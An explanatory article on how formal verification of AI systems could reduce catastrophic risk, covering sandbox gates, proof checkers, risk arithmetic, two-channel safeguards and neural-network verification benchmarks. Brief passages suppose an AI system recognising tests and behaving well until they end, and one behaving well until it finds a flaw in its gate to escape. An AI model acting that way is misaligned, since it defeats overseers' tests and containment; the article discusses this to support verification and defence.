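# How formal verification of AI systems could reduce catastrophic risk

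## What does a formal proof about an AI system establish?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case allowed by the model of that system. Chip makers and software firms already rely on it, including Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon (Wing, 2020, *Trustworthy AI*). Over the past decade, computer scientists have asked whether the same methods could work for artificial intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants face strict certification.

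Part of their concern is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of critical infrastructure or lasting loss of human control. A route is one sequence of events by which an AI system could cause or enable such a catastrophe. The main ones are:

- **Misuse for weapons.** Someone uses an AI system to make a weapon, for instance a biological one, that they could not have made without it.
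- **Misuse for cyberattack.** Someone directs an AI system against the software of hospitals, banks or power grids; Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that leading systems can already find and exploit software flaws at great speed.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.
- **Failure in critical infrastructure.** An AI system that runs a grid or a chemical plant makes a bad decision, with no malice on anyone's part.

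Whether a proof helps block these routes depends on what it proves and what it proves it about. A toy example shows the parts of such a proof.

### A gate around one folder

Suppose a company runs a program it does not trust, perhaps one that an AI system wrote. The program has to save files, so the company gives it a folder called /work and puts a gate between the program and the operating system, the software that controls the disk. The program cannot access the disk directly. It sends the gate a request to write certain data at a certain path, and the gate passes the request on or rejects it. The desired property, in words, is that the gate never lets the program write outside /work.

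A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of the property a system is meant to have. For the gate it could look like this:

$$\forall s \in R^{*},\ \forall w \in W(G, E, s):\ \mathrm{loc}(w) \in F$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every". $R^{*}$ is the set of all finite sequences of requests, $G$ is the gate, $E$ is a description of the operating system, and $W(G,E,s)$ is the set of writes that result when the gate handles the sequence $s$. The formula requires every such write to be to a location in $F$, the set of locations inside /work.

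In the formula, $G$ is a system model, meaning a mathematical description of the program, machine or network that the proof is about. $E$ is a model of the gate's surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property, and outputs yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools back a "yes" with a proof. Wing writes the whole claim as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the object $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in environment $E$.

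The gate is harder to get right than it looks because a path that begins with /work can lead outside that folder. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so /work/../payroll refers to /payroll. A folder can also contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to somewhere else on the disk.

*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues) presents a real, verified gate of this kind for WebAssembly, a portable program format that web browsers and cloud servers use to run code in isolation. The gate confines reads as well as writes, and it also guards memory and network connections. For files, it first expands every symbolic link, and the verifier confirms that none can remain. The verifier then confirms that each path starts from the assigned folder and never climbs above it. The specification tracks this by counting depth along the path, adding one for each file or folder name and subtracting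 one for each pair of dots. Depth must stay at zero or more at every step. Checking only the final depth would miss ../secret.txt, which leaves the folder but ends at depth zero.

A finite proof can cover endless sequences of requests by using induction. Before the program has made any requests, the record of its effects is empty, so no effect breaks the rule. The verifier then shows that if the record was safe before a request, it is still safe afterwards, for each kind of request (the standard interface has 45) and all arguments the program might supply. It follows that the record is safe after any number of requests, in any order. Johnson and colleagues assume throughout that the program is malicious, which makes the result interesting for AI because the proof doesn't depend on how the program works or what it is trying to do.

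WaVe's developers also found an error in Wasmer, a rival gate without such a proof. When a program asked to delete a folder, Wasmer checked the path and computed a safe version of it, but then passed the original path to the operating system. Wasmer applied the check correctly for eight other requests. This is an ordinary mistake that is easy to miss in review, but the code would not have compiled under WaVe's verifier.

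### What remains trusted

A proof is one kind of certificate, an object that others can check to confirm a guarantee. Another kind is a bounding function, a formula that limits how far a system can stray. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which matters when the writer is an AI system and the proof is too long for any person to read.

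Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write both software and proofs, has become the best-known proof checker. In 2026 a team of AI agents used it to write out a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Lean checked the steps, and a separate tool called a comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The comparison is necessary because a checker will accept any valid proof, even if the statement it proves is not the intended one.

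Checkers can have flaws too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of a formal report, according to their account as excerpted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Weeks later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another bug, which made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The usual defense is redundancy. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. That seems right for accidental errors, though an AI system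 that searches for flaws in checkers would be a harder test than the typical human mathematician.

The trusted base is everything a guarantee depends on that is not itself proved. In WaVe, 1,357 of the 7,264 lines of code are trusted, including 43 that state the safety policy and 567 that describe the operating system. An auditor can read that much in an afternoon or two. The trusted base also includes the operating system itself and the verification tool, which for WaVe is a large automatic verifier rather than a small checker.

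For the folder gate, this leaves at least three ways for things to go wrong while the theorem stays true:

- An administrator enters the wrong folder list, so that $F$ includes the payroll records. The gate then lets the program overwrite them, exactly as specified.
- The operating system has a flaw, and a write to one file damages another. The description $E$ had no such behavior in it.
- The program does its harm inside /work. It can delete everything there, or save instructions for making a poison.

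The wrong list and the harm inside the folder are examples of the specification gap, the difference between the property that was proved and the property people wanted. The faulty operating system is an example of the model gap, the difference between the actual system or world and the model of it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge a model gap in their own work. Their proof does not cover the possibility that a second process on the same machine, with the right permissions, could rearrange files between the gate's check and the actual write. It also does not cover programs that run several threads at once, or the loader that brings the program into memory.

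### Proof and testing

Testers run a system on chosen inputs and compare what happens with what should happen. A failed test shows that a failure exists, but a passed test shows only that nobody saw a failure on that input. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) uses logical terms to contrast the "exists" claims made by testing with the "forall" claims made by formal verification.

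Even for the gate, a proof covers far more cases than testing can. WaVe's model of a file request has room for a path of 4,096 bytes, and there are about $10^{9864}$ ways to fill it. Tests can check only a negligible fraction of these. The proof covers all of them because it relies on properties that every path shares once the gate has processed it.

Passing a large number of tests supports a statistical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, from which one might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car with a true rate of exactly one failure per million miles would complete the trial without a failure about 37% of the time. The usual 95% upper confidence bound is about three failures per million miles. The estimate also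 assumes that road conditions stay the same, so it no longer holds if human drivers learn to bully self-driving cars.

Statistics of this kind help least against attackers, who search for failures deliberately rather than picking inputs at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The statistics would be useless if an AI system could recognize a test and behave well until it ended.

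Unlike proofs, tests run the real system, so they can reveal errors in the description of the operating system that a proof about the gate relies on. Johnson and colleagues therefore tested their trusted code with generated inputs for 24 hours per tool. They found no errors in that description, but they did find that the gate failed to close a file handle on shutdown. This fault, which the proved property did not cover, could eventually exhaust the host's supply of file handles. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, similar testing exposed a memory error in the unproved software beneath a proved program. Keles adds that a person can easily check a bug report, but checking a claim of verification requires examining definitions and models that few people understand.

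### Three things people mean by verifying an AI system

A formal proof about an AI system may be about the trained network, the software and hardware around it, or the effects of the system's actions. Each requires a different mathematical model and gives a different guarantee, although all three are called "formal verification".

A neural network is a very large formula whose numerical settings come out of training. The property that researchers most often try to prove about one is robustness. For an image classifier $f$ and a particular photograph $x$, it reads:

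$$\forall x':\ \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

A formal proof can establish that no alteration of a given photograph up to size $\varepsilon$ changes the label an image classifier assigns to it. The proof covers every altered image within that bound, which no set of tests could do. It does not establish that the original label was correct, or anything about other photographs.

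It is hard to choose which property to prove. Wing points out that a network that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, while one that inspects cars as they leave the factory should not. She also observes that a network is only meant to work on data from certain sources, so someone has to specify which data the guarantee should cover. For many tasks, such as recognizing a human being, nobody yet knows how to write a specification. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. That property is easy to write down, but it is a claim about the car and its surroundings, not just the network.

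Proofs about the surrounding software and hardware work like the one about the folder gate. They concern programs, operating systems and chips, whose rules engineers know because they wrote them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes running AI on "verified substrates", such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, from verifying the design of the AI itself. Traditional software has a fixed and known machine model, whereas a robot operates in surroundings its designers only partly know. A proof about the substrate can hold no matter how strangely the network behaves, but it doesn't cover what the network can do through permitted channels.

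The remaining kind of proof concerns the consequences of a system's actions. Suppose the program behind the gate writes a schedule for the valves of a chemical plant into /work, and an operator follows it. The tank may burst even though the gate worked perfectly. Proving that it will not burst requires a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, which here include pressures, temperatures and the people on shift. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues explain, verification can relate inputs to outputs but not to outcomes. They use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that seek a quantitative safety guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier. Any such guarantee is relative to the world model, so it is only as informative about the actual plant as the model is accurate.

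### Why "formally verified" needs an object and a property

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say instead which properties of which system they have verified. This is more than pedantry. A gate that rejects every request satisfies the folder specification perfectly and is useless. The Lean project advertises a theorem about an AI-written version of zlib, a widely used compression library: within a size limit, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. A "compressor" that leaves its input untouched would satisfy that theorem as well. (The actual program does compress; the point is that this theorem alone does not require it to.)

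A good announcement of a proof states the conditions under which it holds. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an October 2026 news report, describes proofs by Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash under stated conditions. The proofs apply to single-threaded, statically linked programs for one family of processors, in a modelled version of Linux. Anthropic stressed that the proofs do not make the software free of bugs.

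The phrase can be even more misleading when applied to AI systems. A company could truthfully announce a "formally verified AI" after proving that small changes to a hundred photographs don't change a classifier's labels, or that a chatbot's software cannot write outside one folder. Neither proof would show whether the system would help someone make a biological weapon. That property would matter far more, but "helps someone make a weapon" has no agreed mathematical definition and, as Wing remarked, people can verify only what they can formalize.

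## How could a proof lower the chance of a catastrophe?

A proof lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if it changes what happens outside the computer, and for that several other things have to go right. Take a machine that builds DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the applications that don't need a complex specification. Suppose a manufacturer sells one. Its proof prevents an engineered epidemic only if all of the following hold:

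1. Someone would otherwise have caused an epidemic this way. If nobody has both the wish and the skill, even with an AI system's help, the proof can be flawless and the risk stays where it was.
2. Some property of the machine would stop them. "It never builds a sequence on this list" might do so. No property of a synthesizer stops a person who steals a pathogen from a laboratory.
3. Engineers can write the property down. A list of known pathogens is easy. "Any sequence that could cause an epidemic" is what people want, and it requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease.
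4. Someone proves it. Failure here is easy to see, unless the manufacturer proves something simpler (that the screening program never crashes, say) and advertises that instead.
5. The machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. A software update or a replaced control board can break this link without anyone touching the proof.
6. The proof's assumptions hold while the machine is in use. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware underneath, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.
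7. The attacker doesn't succeed some other way, for instance with an older machine.
8. Enough manufacturers adopt the design. If one popular brand does not, the proof mostly determines which brand an attacker buys.

When people cannot specify or prove a property, they know it before they deploy anything, but they may not notice other failures, such as a wrong specification, which can pass every check. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. Monitoring software on the Airbus A300 treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The plane was stalling and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor followed its specification and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

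It can also be hard to know whether a proof describes the system being assessed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), treats this as an open problem. A regulator who did not carry out the verification needs a good reason to believe that the proof is about this system, sometimes without seeing the system's confidential details.

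A proof's assumptions tend to become less reliable the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound for a property proved over $n$ steps of operation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the property holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, this bound is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. They suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup if they appear. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

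### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how the links combine. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose an AI system could lead to a catastrophe by three routes, with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1% over some period. The routes are mutually exclusive, so the total is 4%. A proof covers 60% of the ways the 2% route could unfold. Its assumptions hold with probability 0.9. Of the attempts it blocks, 30% succeed by another route, and half of the relevant systems adopt it. The reduction in risk is:

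$$0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.3) \times 0.5 = 0.00378$$

The total therefore falls by about 0.38 percentage points, from 4% to about 3.6%. This is a reduction of less than a tenth, even though the proof sounds as if it removes most of the largest risk.

Improving one factor at a time gives:

| Change | Reduction, in percentage points | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 3.62% |
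| Assumptions always hold | 0.42 | 3.58% |
| No blocked attempt succeeds elsewhere | 0.54 | 3.46% |
| The proof covers the whole 2% route | 0.63 | 3.37% |
| Every relevant system adopts it | 0.76 | 3.24% |
| All four together | 2.00 | 2.00% |

Because the factors multiply, the weakest one, adoption, has the most room for improvement. Making the assumptions certain could take a team years, and would reduce the risk by as much as raising adoption from 50% to about 56%. The same proof aimed at one of the 1% routes would remove only 0.19 percentage points of risk. Even if every factor were perfect, a proof for the largest route would leave half of the original risk, because it wouldn't cover the other two routes.

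The calculation probably overstates the benefit of adoption. It treats the half of developers who adopt verification as typical, but careful developers are more likely to adopt it and may account for less of the risk. If adopters accounted for only a fifth of the risk, the total risk would be 3.85%.

The 30% is the least certain number because it depends on how many other ways into the system there are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing only the parts people can formally define still substantially reduces the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that guarantees for some modules leave people with less to control actively.

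Removing some of a system's weaknesses may not make a break-in much less likely. If a system has ten separate weaknesses and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and exploiting each, the attacker gets in about 97% of the time. Removing five of the weaknesses lowers that to 83%, and removing nine lowers it to 30%. Against a persistent attacker, most of the benefit comes from closing the last few gaps. A proof that rules out only some weaknesses helps more when each attempt is expensive or likely to expose the attacker.

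### The argument for a guarantee can be wrong

So far the proof's assumptions have failed one time in ten, and this hardly mattered because the other factors were worse. It matters far more when someone claims that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given its probability on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then:

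$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a developer offers a guarantee that the risk from its AI system is one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does:

$$P(X) = 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

The chance of a catastrophe is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A stronger theorem would barely lower the risk, even if the developer improved the claim to one in a billion or proved the catastrophe impossible. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the risk.

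Physicists have put the probability of a catastrophe far below one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so a court or regulator can learn very little from the figure except that the physicists are confident.

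Is a 1% chance of a flaw reasonable? Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. But a biomedical paper is also a poor stand-in for a machine-checked proof, and here it helps to split the ways an argument can fail. Ord and colleagues distinguish the background theory ($T$), the model built from it ($M$) and the calculations ($C$). If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then:

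$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

A proof checker deals mainly with the calculations. An influential safety analysis for the RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on an argument of around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is far larger than the claimed risk. Machine checking could remove much of that doubt, at least for errors in the mathematics.

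A formal proof would not have helped with Castle Bravo, the American nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A proof that the yield could not exceed eight megatons in that model might still have been valid. Automating proofs therefore won't be enough to make guarantees easy to obtain. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over proving, trust in a guarantee will depend mainly on its specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

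An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, however. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the fact that Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers exist only where planets survive, so they could not have observed anything else. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The risk therefore depends heavily on $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. In the AI example, other safeguards could reduce this term from 1% to 0.1% without any improvement to the proof, which would bring the risk down to about one in 91,000.

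Extra uncertainty could raise or lower an estimate of a moderate risk, but it tends to raise an estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that the uncertainty never disappears, since every new argument might also be flawed, but reply that an independent argument still reduces it. For example, the later black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first argues that any black holes the collider produced would decay. It then argues that if they were stable, they would be unable to shed their electric charge. Finally, it shows that even if both arguments are wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

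### A simple safeguard beside a complex one

Engineers apply the same idea to machines. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults, so its target was to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

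It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of two such systems, but that is usually wrong. Some demands are harder than others, and one that defeats the first system is likelier to defeat the second. Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication works. Call the complex system channel A, and let $p_A$ be the probability that it fails on a randomly selected demand. Channel B is so simple that it might be "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. Let $p_B$ be the probability that it is not perfect. Then:

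$$P(\text{system fails on a random demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the system's probability of failure is the probability that both conditions hold. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next, so knowing that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A fails on a given demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

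This independence holds only for given values of $p_A$ and $p_B$. In practice assessors have to estimate both, and the estimates can move together. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be bad news for B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels, and use assessors' estimates $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the rest:

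$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

Littlewood and Rushby suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$ as plausible and conservative values, which give about two failures per 100,000 demands, half of them from $C$. A much more thorough proof of B that lowered $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$ would still leave about one failure per 100,000 demands. These values are judgments rather than measurements, and they admit that nobody had experience of assessing a probability of imperfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* because assessors' beliefs about the two channels remain linked.

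A formal proof of B is evidence for a low $p_B$, but B can have a valid proof and still be imperfect if its specification is wrong. Shared causes of failure can also be hard to spot. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer had disabled both the fuel control and the backup warning. Littlewood and Rushby would have had the monitor check how fuel was distributed among the tanks, a property taken from the aircraft's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

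The two-channel design suits AI because nobody needs to understand the complex channel. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies it to a machine-learned sensor. Simple guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted limits, and a recovery action brings it back. The guards don't use machine learning because it could make their behavior impossible to verify. The folder gate is the same kind of guard, placed around an untrusted program.

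If channel A is a capable AI system, however, the multiplication may no longer be justified. It assumes that B's faults don't influence when A fails, which is reasonable for a reactor's control software because it does not look for weaknesses in its backup. An AI system that wanted to escape its gate might behave well until it found a flaw in the gate. A's failures would then depend on B's imperfection, and the small $p_A$ measured in testing would offer no protection. In the worst case the bound rises to $p_B$ alone, which on Littlewood and Rushby's figures is one in 100 instead of about two in 100,000. A human attacker who controls the AI system's inputs can have the same effect. In these cases nearly all the assurance has to come from the gate, so a tenfold improvement in the quality of its proof and specification matters much more than it would at Sizewell.

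### Effects beyond the blocked route

A proof can also matter without blocking anything itself. Ammann names direct, ecosystem and discursive pathways by which ARIA's programme could have an impact.

Direct impact comes from the verified systems the programme pays for, starting with cybersecurity. This corresponds to the chain above, and Ammann expects it to be the easiest impact to measure during the programme, because users can compare a verified component with what they had before.

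Ecosystem impact comes from tools. ARIA plans to release an open-source toolkit, and if it makes verification cheaper, other people may build the most important applications after the programme has ended. In the illustrative calculation, cheaper verification would improve the weak factors. If coverage rose from 60% to 80% and adoption from 50% to 75%, the reduction would double, to 0.76 points. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers have to pay for thorough testing again with each new AI system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly, whereas specifications and proof methods may carry over. Reuse seems more plausible for a gate, which can stay the same when the AI behind it changes, than for a proof about the AI itself.

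Discursive impact is a change in what people believe is achievable. A regulator is unlikely to demand a quantitative guarantee that no one has produced, and a deployed example makes the demand easier to defend. Ammann thinks this kind of impact builds slowly but lasts. It will also be the hardest kind to trace, because a regulator who changes her mind usually has several reasons.

These indirect effects can also raise risk. Ammann hopes that guarantees will let organizations use AI in safety-critical work, such as balancing an energy grid, where a lack of trust now limits its use. Wider use would make more of the world depend on AI systems and on the assumptions in their proofs. If it raised the two 1% routes in the illustrative calculation to 1.2% each, the total would be 4.02%, slightly higher than with no proof.

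Proofs might also help two companies or states agree to limit a dangerous kind of AI development. Each might be willing to do so if it could tell whether the other was doing the same. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that certificates suit this purpose because rivals can check them with little trust in one another. They point to nuclear treaties that depended to a significant extent on each side's ability to verify the other's activities. The safety benefit comes from the limits themselves, which the proofs only make checkable.

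*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work for the hardware that trains AI systems. A device in one state could confirm to another state that a model scored below some limit on an automated test of dangerous capabilities, without revealing the model. It could also stop training once a model exceeded the limit. This might ease a race in which each state cuts corners on safety because it fears the others will. But both states would have to agree on a test, and the device would confirm only the score, so a model that was dangerous in some way the test missed would still get a valid certificate.

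## Can the neural network itself be verified?

Researchers can prove useful properties of small neural networks and some properties of fairly large image classifiers. Nobody has proved that a large language model won't behave dangerously. Faster computers alone wouldn't change that, because most of the properties today's tools can prove aren't the ones that matter for a catastrophe.

### Bounds and cases

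Each neuron in a network adds up numbers from the layer before it, using weights that come out of training, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. A person can see that the network computes the absolute value of $x$, so the claim is true. A verification tool needs a method that also works when nobody can see what the network computes, and it can't try every $x$ because there are infinitely many.

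Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, since the true range is 0 to 1. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it allows both to output 1 together, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

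Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ gives the true range. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ is between 0 and 1. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y$ is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so they prove the claim.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Linear bound propagation limits each neuron with a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed number. Over this range, the line $(x+1)/2$ is never below $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ is never below $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The $x$ terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The bound is still loose at $x = 0$, where it allows $y$ to be as high as 1 though its true value is 0. This looseness builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, so the strongest tools compute linear bounds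 first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose, a method called "branch and bound".

Splitting can require a huge amount of computation. A neuron is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative within the region under study. Each undecided neuron has two cases, so $n$ of them have up to $2^n$ combinations. In the example, only two of the four combinations matter, because $x$ and $-x$ have opposite signs. But if each of $n$ undecided neurons depended on a different network input, all $2^n$ combinations would occur. Good bounds often rule out huge groups of cases at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

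Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one, or ruling them all out, is as hard in the worst case as a large family of problems with no known method that is always fast.

Logic puzzles show why verifying a neural network can be hard. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$, which equals 0 only if a and b are false and c is true. A network that combines many such conditions can reach a certain output only if some assignment satisfies all of them, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 networks from such puzzles to test verifiers. Four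 tools solved all of them within the time limit, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The worst case is real, but it is a poor guide to how hard a particular network will be to verify.

### Networks that advise pilots

Before Reluplex, specialized tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Splitting on every neuron would give $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

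Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with a trial value for every neuron and temporarily allows some of those values to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one by one and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs don't work, so many neurons never need a split.

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and an intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and outputs one of five advisories. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never report it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. People could write down these safety properties because each input is a physical quantity, unlike the pixels in a photograph or the words in a prompt.

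The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, and the best tool settled many in about two seconds. They found proofs for 139 of the problems and counterexamples for the other 47. Counterexamples are also useful before a network flies, because each one gives engineers an exact situation in which the network breaks the rule.

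### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which organizers run verification tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The time limit was 20 seconds for each sentence-classifier problem and averaged 20 minutes for the VGGNet16 image problems.

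The 94% makes the tools look somewhat better than they are. Almost a third of the problems concerned two tiny sentence classifiers with around 4,000 parameters, the numbers that training sets. α,β-CROWN settled all of these and about 91% of the rest. It is more informative to look at the kinds of network separately:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories suit the aircraft's positions | 186 of 186 |
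| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Proposed grid settings nearly respect physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image don't change the label | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change the label | 36 of 45, with no proofs |
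| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of 1/255 per color value don't change the label | 123 of 200 |

The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the tools did much worse on them. Some of the VGGNet16 problems alter only a single pixel, so the tools can probably tell whether most neurons are on or off without splitting them into cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also multiply internal values. A tool can split a ReLU neuron into two cases and treat it as linear in each, but no finite number of splits makes multiplication linear in every case.

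The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer benchmark, had already made it easier by using networks with only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. These networks label only about 60% of images correctly. But the developers had also left out images that a simple method could verify, so a random selection of images would have given a higher score.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Its answers may be correct, but this benchmark can't confirm them because the benchmark's developers had also removed images for which they could find a successful attack. A broken tool that always answered "proved" would have scored 200 as well, and the developers warn that the benchmark may not expose such faults. On other benchmarks, ACT gave 10 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

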